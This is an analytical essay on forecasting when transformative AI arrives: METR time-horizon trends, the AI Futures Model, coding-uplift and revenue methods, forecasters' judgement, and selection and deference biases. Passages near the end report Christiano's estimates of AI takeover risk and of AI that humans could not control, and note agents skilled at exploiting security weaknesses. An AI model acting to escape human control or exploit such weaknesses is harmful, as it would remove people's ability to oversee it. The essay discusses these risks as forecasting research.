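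Researchers start from an increasingly rough measurement. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80 per cent horizon of three hours and six minutes. That result alone took one doubling off every row of the table. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming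 harder to measure as they improve.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

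Forecasters still have to choose which period to measure the horizon's growth over. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025. The essay predicts that this faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, at the same rapid rate once it uses a large share of their computing power. The choice between four and seven months changes the date when the horizon reaches one year by more than two and a half years.

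A doubling of AI's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may poorly predict progress on longer tasks.

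No experiment has established the required horizon. METR (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from horizons of months or years, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with others. Nobody knows whether a system that could do a three-year solo programming task could also run a three-year project with colleagues and changing goals. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough to automate coding or whether it would take 100 years. Those answers are more than ten doublings apart, the distance between the first and last rows of the table. He had settled on three years for his own forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that he had cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

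### Simulating AI research

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is meant to represent those causes explicitly. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder needs fewer skills than a superhuman AI researcher, which must also have good research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results.

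The model measures progress in effective compute, as Davidson's did, but it sets the requirement differently. In the original version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model then uses the past relationship between time horizon and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute that would take. It projects computing power, the number of human researchers and the efficiency of AI software to find when effective compute reaches that level. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a probability distribution instead of one date.

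AI also contributes to its own progress in the model. The mathematics is easier to follow in a simplified version by Thomas Kwa, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Let f be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the labour available for each of these rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). When AI can do half of the tasks, this doubles. When it can do nine tenths, it rises tenfold. Software efficiency, S, then grows at the rate

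S′ ÷ S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^−β

where L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ represent diminishing returns to adding more of each, and β represents how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Finally, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. Better software lets AI do more of the research, and more automated research produces better software. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

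Kwa's version has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses" from other models and asking around. The result depends most on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. He could not usefully test the model on past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

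The AI Futures Model also assumes that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. Steady exponential growth never gets there, so the model favours faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling is easier than the last. This has a large effect on the dates. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 reaches one work-year in July 2028 and becomes infinite by August 2029. With steady four-month doublings, it would reach one work-year in October 2029. This example shortens the doubling times directly, whereas the actual model reduces the effective compute that later doublings need and works out the calendar time from that.

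Kokotajlo's own settings in December 2025 gave 2029 as the date for an automated coder. Switching only the growth assumption to exponential moved this to 2034. Kwa found that varying how much easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Researchers cannot tell from existing data whether growth is exponential or faster, because a curve that will soon bend sharply upwards looks much like an ordinary exponential until it does. The recent speed-up could be the start of the bend, but Kokotajlo thought it more likely that companies had temporarily accelerated progress by expanding reinforcement learning.

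After the automated coder stage, the model simulates improvements in research taste until AI makes human researchers obsolete. It then simulates the growth towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project trusts this part of the model less. In 38 per cent of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings, better research taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the one before. There is little evidence to choose between these outcomes because no AI has reached this stage.

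A model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. When the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its median estimate for full coding automation shifted later by three to five years, mostly because the group corrected how the model represented automated research. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much partly capable systems would help. The group says that only some of the new model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

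### Coding speed and revenue as alternatives

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with using time horizons to set the requirement. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons: nobody can say which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree sharply about faster-than-exponential growth. They added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue.

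Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors track the amount above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. In the simplest version, the waiting time is:

time = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that growth would finish in May 2028.

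The authors like this method because the estimated date depends less on the requirement chosen. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 for an automated coder, but using that figure instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. With time horizons, plausible requirements can give dates that are years apart.

The current uplift is much less certain. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a current uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

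The doubling time comes from even weaker evidence. The figure from Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the later model was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he trusted two colleagues who thought progress was slower.

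A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that making programmers 20 times faster doesn't show a company could do without them. If a small part of the work still requires a person, dismissing everyone would halt the project. The full model uses an assumed distribution of coding tasks to calculate when AI can do them all, so it doesn't rely on a single uplift figure. But the number of very hard tasks and the extra capability they need are also assumptions, and today's average speed-up provides little information about either.

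The revenue method uses figures that are easier to observe. It relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so it could rise without any improvement in AI's ability to code. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five- to sevenfold.

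All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the dates they produced. The agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one peculiar measure. But the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they already knew roughly when they expected an automated coder. The authors acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs for it.

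Each author weighted the three methods and then adjusted the combined result. Their dates for an automated coder in August 2026, before the revision in November and assuming that development went as fast as technically possible, were as follows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
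| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three work together, use the same model and discuss the same evidence, but their medians differ by more than two years and their 90 per cent dates by 40 years.

### Judgement before and after the calculation

Many timelines involve no explicit model. Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes model-based predictions from judgement-based ones, which are rough estimates that may draw on models but are not their direct output. The same person can give both. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040, about a decade earlier than the median in her report. She attributed the changes largely to thinking more and talking to people "rather than updates from events in the world", according to a remark quoted in a discussion at Astral Codex Ten.

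People who build forecasting models also adjust the results using their own judgment. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which he put the chance at 90 per cent from 2062 to 2085. Lifland had made a similar correction to the previous model and thought events had supported it. In August 2026, Halstead cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent because the output seemed too confident.

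Kokotajlo said the model's forecast conflicted with his sense that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. He mostly relied on the model, but gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well over the previous decade. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He left the median unchanged and spread the probability more widely in both directions. Outsiders can't check how much weight the private information deserved, though they can rerun the model with different inputs.

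Kokotajlo also estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*, and stretches the rest of its timetable accordingly. The scenario began in the spring of 2025 and reached an automated coder 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75 per cent of that speed, reaching an automated coder would take 2.3 years, until mid-2027. The overall speed depends on which predictions he includes and how he averages them. The method also assumes that the remaining steps will follow in roughly the order he imagined.

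Even a forecast that mostly follows a trend can contain a judgement of this kind. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring METR's 50 per cent time horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, the measurement for Opus 4.6 made her think that 24 hours was much too low.

Judgement can also affect a result before anyone runs the calculation. In the same Astral Codex Ten discussion, a reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined the outcome of the biological anchors report in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs until the date looked reasonable again, without intending to deceive anyone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had considered this and found it less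 convincing the more he looked into it. Cotra had relied on almost the only suitable study of algorithmic progress, and even a generous reading of it would have given too late a date. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had changed about five other parts of the model, so she'd had many ways to reach an earlier date in 2020.

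## The view that short estimates reflect knowledge

Every method of forecasting when transformative AI will arrive relies on estimates of numbers that nobody can measure yet, such as the length of task an AI must handle before it can replace a programming team. People who give short timelines extra weight think a small group of researchers is better able to estimate these numbers than AI researchers in general.

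### The argument from combined expertise

A forecaster needs to know how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Judging the speed requires studying current systems, including where they fail and how quickly those failures disappear. The forecaster also has to work out what a general mind, or a dangerous one, would do that current systems cannot, because that determines the remaining distance.

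Most people who publish on AI specialise in neither question. Someone can publish at a leading conference without having directed coding agents or asked what abilities an AI would need to escape human control. In Grace's survey, only about a tenth of respondents had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Proponents also argue that people who have studied both questions have spent years looking for something that would stop AI from becoming general or dangerous, and have found little. Some have also seen unreleased systems. On this view, their agreement on early dates is therefore a reason for everyone else to expect AI sooner.

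Williams (2026) makes a version of this argument for outsiders in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He thinks it is wrong to dismiss talk of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, because many well-informed people take it seriously, including pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records. He also points out that their claims combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast. An outsider could therefore accept their view of the direction while doubting their dates.

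### Ryan Greenblatt's changing estimate

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety and security organisation. He forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, the point at which AI can do all the work of building better AI. At the start of 2025 he gave this a 25 per cent chance by the start of 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by the start of 2033. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he cut these figures to 15 and 45 per cent.

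Greenblatt had thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring METR's 50 per cent time horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model could explain the difference. He expected it to double about every 170 days from then on, which put 80 per cent success on month-long tasks about four years away.

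He did not think success on those tasks would be enough. His median estimate for then automating research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, was around two more years. Automating the rest of the research would take perhaps another three to 18 months. Adding these figures to August 2025 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, close to his overall estimate.

Because he spelled out his steps, readers can see what would have changed his mind. An AI that succeeded at month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time before 2028 would have made him expect full automation much sooner. He gave this a 25 per cent chance, since the horizon would have had to double every 96 days. Full automation before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

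In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate from 15 per cent to just under 30. Several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had exceeded his expectations. He had also written software to organise the work of AI agents and given them two programming projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work.

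Agents can easily check their own work on projects like these. They write tests, run them and keep correcting their mistakes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

Much AI research is harder to check. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made only a few days' to slightly over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt judged that matching the research taste of the best human experts was "at least several years away" at the current rate.

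By August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, as he explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He expected AI to outperform people at every job around 2033, although he thought this would probably happen within a year of AI research being fully automated. His main reason was that AI research suits the way companies train AI. They can give a model thousands of small research problems, such as training a tiny language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and score each result automatically. Partial success is visible, which it often isn't in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add together.

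### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He previously led similar work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. He later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

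Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, in an interview from 16 November (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling them. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He put the three-year risk near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

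Christiano's main short-term worry is the feedback loop in which AI takes over AI development and speeds it up. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR found, in a report that November, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

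His forecast would change if companies slowed down. He thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to 12 months. He also regards the date as unsettled, since he called it urgent to find out whether AI capable of overthrowing a government was three, six or 12 months away. Evidence that automated research was producing less than METR's report suggested would presumably lower his estimate. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raised one possible sign of this when he asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

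### What expertise would consist of

Greenblatt and Christiano know a great deal about AI, but that may not make them experts on when it will transform the world. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that no established field studies this question and no job or qualification makes someone an expert on it. He listed AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability, the economics of growth and the history of technological hype among the relevant subjects. He thought such forecasting was more like predicting an election or trading in financial markets than like academic research.

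Karnofsky also objected to relying only on AI researchers. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, which they know something about but don't specialise in. His objection supports the claim that publishing in AI is not enough, but it also applies to AGI-focused researchers. Someone can understand language models and have well-developed ideas about minds without knowing how fast economies adopt new technology.

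Forecasters may also lack knowledge of the work that AI would have to do. Patel told Greenblatt that it is easy to get lost in abstractions when discussing jobs one doesn't understand, which is why he keeps asking when AI will replace his video editors. Greenblatt thought this would happen at about the same time as the full automation of AI research, though he said it depended heavily on how much effort companies put into understanding video. Few AI researchers know video editing, chip manufacturing or politics well enough to say what makes them difficult. This matters less for forecasts of automated AI research, because these forecasters know that job first-hand.

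Karnofsky's forecast shows that combining many kinds of knowledge does not always produce an early date. He drew on technical reports that machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists had reviewed. He estimated that transformative AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. He noted that this was not far from what AI researchers were predicting at the time.

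### The search for obstacles

The lack of known obstacles is good evidence only if people have looked hard enough to find them. Karnofsky described a serious search. He and his colleagues suspected that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI, and wanted to find any fatal flaw in the idea. When they first consulted AI researchers and economists, they could not state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them, so they wrote the technical reports, paid for outside reviews and published the results. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky thought the hypothesis survived.

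He still worried that the people discussing the subject were few, similar and insular, and that the best critics might find it too silly to engage with. He thought publicising the argument was the best way to attract those critics, and that waiting for a consensus could waste years that people could use to prepare.

The debate between Patel and Greenblatt is an example of testing a possible obstacle. Patel argued that AI had answered particular mathematical questions but had not invented anything comparable to group theory, and that AI research might also depend on new ways of thinking. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI was already making smaller conceptual advances. He also considered machine learning much shallower than mathematics. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, are among its most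 celebrated ideas and take little time to explain.

Patel then asked why reasoning models had taken so long when so many researchers were trying to build them in 2022. If clever ideas were enough, he argued, they should not have had to wait for far more computing power. Greenblatt answered that faster experiments with fewer bugs would have helped, and that abundant computing power partly makes up for poor choices in setting up experiments. He conceded that the AI systems of the time only matched mediocre researchers, who contribute little. They therefore disagree mostly about how far extra research labour can replace computing power, and understanding minds does not settle that question.

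Greenblatt thinks the main remaining obstacle is taste, which he found by trying to automate his own safety research. His agents often made poor choices or rated weak work as good. Standard tests can miss this weakness because companies train their models on whatever they can score. Skills that are hard to score may improve more slowly without anyone measuring the delay. Daily experience with AI agents seems to give forecasters useful knowledge, but it gave Greenblatt reasons for later dates as well as earlier ones.

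METR's staff also looked for obstacles inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), their report found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, some people who study cognition, such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, believe they have already identified an obstacle, namely missing ideas about intelligence.

### Unexplained intuitions and published models

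In December 2024, Kaj Sotala complained that people justified short timelines by long reflection or by what company staff believed. He wanted someone to describe the limitations of current models and explain how developers would overcome them. He also cited a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop on how far away AGI was. About 17 per cent expected it within five years, while 37 per cent thought it would take at least 20. Even people interested enough in AGI to attend such a workshop did not agree on an early date.

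Forecasters have since published the kind of reasoning that Sotala wanted. Greenblatt laid out his steps from month-long tasks to full automation, and the AI Futures Project released its model and its authors' settings. For their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues compared several methods of dating a superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating recent improvements in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

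An explicit model lets a critic say which number is wrong and calculate how much it matters, which isn't possible when the only support for an estimate is "I've thought about this a lot". But an explicit model can still have poor inputs. In August 2026, the version with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's report implied. The authors were unsure why the model had been wrong.

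Part of Sotala's complaint also applies to their update. The biggest influence on it was METR's report, which relied on evidence from inside Anthropic. People at the company seem to believe that AI is speeding up their research, and much of the new forecast depends on whether they are right.

### What insiders have seen

Some forecasters have evidence that the public lacks. METR's staff got unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state which findings depended on redacted material, so readers know which findings they have to take on trust.

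Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had access to it were very uncertain how to put it together. Inside evidence might justify an earlier date, but an outsider cannot tell how much earlier.

Mowshowitz thinks many people should not have needed the report by three METR researchers to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He thinks many of the November revisions were overdue because, in his view, forecasters had given company statements too little weight. But he also warned that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

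A forecaster can take company claims seriously without adopting them, as Greenblatt did with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he restated this as a claim that events could prove false, considered what would have to happen along the way and concluded that the prediction was unlikely to come true. Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among those who commented on or discussed the draft. Such discussion probably improves the reasoning, but it also means that these forecasters' dates are not independent.

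### What a mind requires and what danger requires

Knowing what a mind requires can make a forecast earlier, if an ability that seemed essential turns out to be unnecessary, or later, if the forecaster discovers a requirement that others had missed. It can also narrow the range of likely dates without making the forecast earlier.

In August 2025, for example, Greenblatt thought that people use much the same skills for a project of several years as for one of several months, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for either. He therefore expected an AI that could manage months to manage years soon afterwards. He saw little reason to expect a shortcut before that point, so he expected slower progress at first and faster progress later. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the time horizon would double twice as fast as he expected before AI mastered month-long tasks.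 He thought Kokotajlo would say about 35 per cent.

Progress then came faster than this view suggested. Redwood Research reported that by April 2026 Greenblatt believed progress on easily checked programming tasks was already faster than exponential, which he had expected to happen somewhat later. The new evidence came from watching AI systems work, not from a better theory of minds.

Christiano's case is similar. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the future he describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. If so, his early date came from recent evidence rather than from his ideas about how advanced AI could become dangerous. He used those ideas to identify which developments to watch for, and the evidence convinced him that those developments were close.

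An AI system may not need to be fully general to be dangerous. Greenblatt expects AI to master AI research first and then make four or five years' worth of progress in one year, acquiring other abilities along the way. The first system to master AI research could therefore be bad at most jobs. He also found agents "quite good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer security, a narrow skill that is already dangerous. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans little chance of controlling it.

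If these researchers are right, someone who waits for AI to match every human ability will expect danger too late. It would be more useful to know which abilities are enough to automate research or defeat human control. But this reasoning assumes that AI can learn to do AI research without broad judgement. If good research taste depends on much of what makes human thinking general, AI that can automate research will arrive no sooner than AI with general abilities.

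### How much their agreement should count

Early dates from well-informed people are evidence only to the extent that those people would have given later dates if AI were further away. In terms of odds, an outsider can write:

new odds = old odds × P(early dates if AI is near) ÷ P(early dates if AI is not near)

Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within ten years. If researchers understand the problem well enough to be three times as likely to give early dates when AI is near as when it is not, their early dates should raise that chance to 43 per cent. If the ratio is only one and a half, perhaps because the field attracts people who already expect AI soon, the chance rises to 27 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio. Greenblatt lengthened his forecast in 2025, which suggests that his dates respond to evidence. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress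 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts predicted progress over the previous 18 months better than superforecasters did, though both groups expected too little.

Well-informed people also agree less than the argument assumes. Ege Erdil has studied AI trends as a researcher at Epoch AI, yet his timeline is later than Kokotajlo's. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an explosive acceleration would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 per cent, and his median for full automation was 2040, which is too late to count as a short timeline under the ten-year rule. Both nevertheless thought their probabilities were not very different. Erdil also agreed with Kokotajlo that even a 20 per cent chance of such systems in little more than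 two years was enough to require a serious plan.

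## The view that short estimates reflect who joins the field and whom they listen to

AGI-focused researchers might give early dates even if they had no special knowledge about timing. People who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it, and once they do, they work alongside colleagues who expect the same. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much of the gap between this group's estimates and everyone else's comes from such sorting and how much from knowledge.

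### Three explanations for one gap

In 2015, Grace offered three explanations for why the median AGI researcher gave a date for human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher did. One was that human-level AI might be near, and that AGI researchers might have the expertise to see this before others do because they work closely on it. Other AI researchers would be partly informed, so their dates would fall between those of AGI researchers and the public.

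Another was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Someone trying to build AGI is forecasting when their own project will be finished, so this tendency would shorten their timeline. It should have less effect on people who study the dangers of AGI without trying to build it.

Grace's remaining explanation was selection. Researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in it, so AGI researchers would give earlier dates than their colleagues even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed. She found it hard to imagine that selection caused none of the gap.

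If expertise explains the gap, other people should listen to AGI researchers more than to anyone else. If the planning fallacy or selection explains it, they should correct for the bias, and the right correction depends on which it is. Grace looked for clues in the shapes of the curves showing what share of each group expected human-level AI by each year. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would produce a curve like the early part of the general researchers' curve, with late dates missing or rarer. Expertise might rule out some dates or narrow the range of predictions.

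All three explanations fitted the data about equally well. The gap between the two groups was small among the optimists and much larger among the pessimists. Halving everyone's waiting time would have this effect, because it takes 50 years off a forecast of 100 years but only five off a forecast of ten. Removing the people with late dates would do the same, as would knowledge that ruled out the distant future. Each group had too few people for the finer details of the curves to distinguish between these explanations.

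### How selection moves an average

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains in more detail how selection could shorten estimates. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on factors such as their general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI, AGI researchers will give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned the same facts.

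An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that everyone who might join the field guesses how many years remain until transformative AI. The guesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 15, and nobody knows more than anyone else. Only people who guess less than 20 years join. The average guess inside the field is then:

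average inside = μ − σ × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where z = (cut-off − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the mean of all the guesses and σ is their standard deviation. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under it to the left of z. The cut-off of 20 years is ten years below the mean, so z is −10 ÷ 15, or about −0.67. The height of the curve there is 0.319 and the area to the left is 0.253, so about a quarter of people join. The shift is 15 × 0.319 ÷ 0.253, or about 19 years, so the average guess inside the field is about 11 years.

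The people who stay out guess about 36 years on average. A survey would therefore find a gap of 25 years between insiders and outsiders, even though neither group knows more than the other. About six of those years arise because the sorting also makes the outsiders' average too late. AI Impacts similarly attributes part of the gap between the real groups to excessive pessimism among those who stay out, but most of it to the smaller group who join.

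Actual sorting is much less strict. If people who guessed less than 20 years were three times as likely to join the field as everyone else, the average guess inside it would be about 24 years, only six years lower than with no sorting. The bell curve also includes a few people who guess that transformative AI has already arrived, and leaving them out raises the average under strict sorting from 11 years to about 13.

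The shift also depends on how much people disagree. If the standard deviation were five years instead of 15, and the most optimistic quarter still joined, the shift would be about six years instead of 19. Selection matters most when there is little evidence and opinions vary widely. This is true of AI timelines, as the wide disagreement in Grace's 2023 survey showed.

AI Impacts estimates that selection makes AGI researchers' dates at most about two decades too early compared with those of other AI researchers. Most of the plausible biases, including wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, push towards early dates, so selection alone probably accounts for no more than the whole gap between the two groups. But AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could push either way. If studying the problem closely made AGI researchers more cautious, selection would have to outweigh that caution to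 produce the gap, and its effect could be larger than two decades. The estimate also relies on the same small dataset as Grace's comparison.

The argument applies only to personal judgements. If a date follows from an explicit procedure that others can check, it does not matter who carried it out. A sceptic who analysed METR's data on time horizons would find much the same doubling time as an enthusiast. But the sceptic might disagree about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's programmers, a figure that Daniel Kokotajlo revised because a new AI model had impressed him. Selection can still affect a published forecasting model through choices like this.

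Experience in AI does not seem to explain the early dates in a more recent survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of people who made predictions about AI in 2025. Of these, 73 per cent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half the group expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. The published researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected the same milestone much later. An interest in rapid progress may have drawn people to the Epoch survey. Another possible explanation is that newcomers understand the latest systems better than established researchers do, because the field changes so quickly.

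### Ten opinions from one source

People in the field also adopt one another's estimates. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), the researcher Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report a timeline had formed their own view. People might be treating one another's opinions as independent when all of them came from about ten people. They would then become too confident, because they would mistake each repetition for new evidence.

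Clarke and McCaffary (2023) tested this with a survey in October 2022, open to anyone on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, which is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In *Deference on AI timelines*, they report that 91 people ranked the three sources they deferred to most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Weighting first choices more heavily changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

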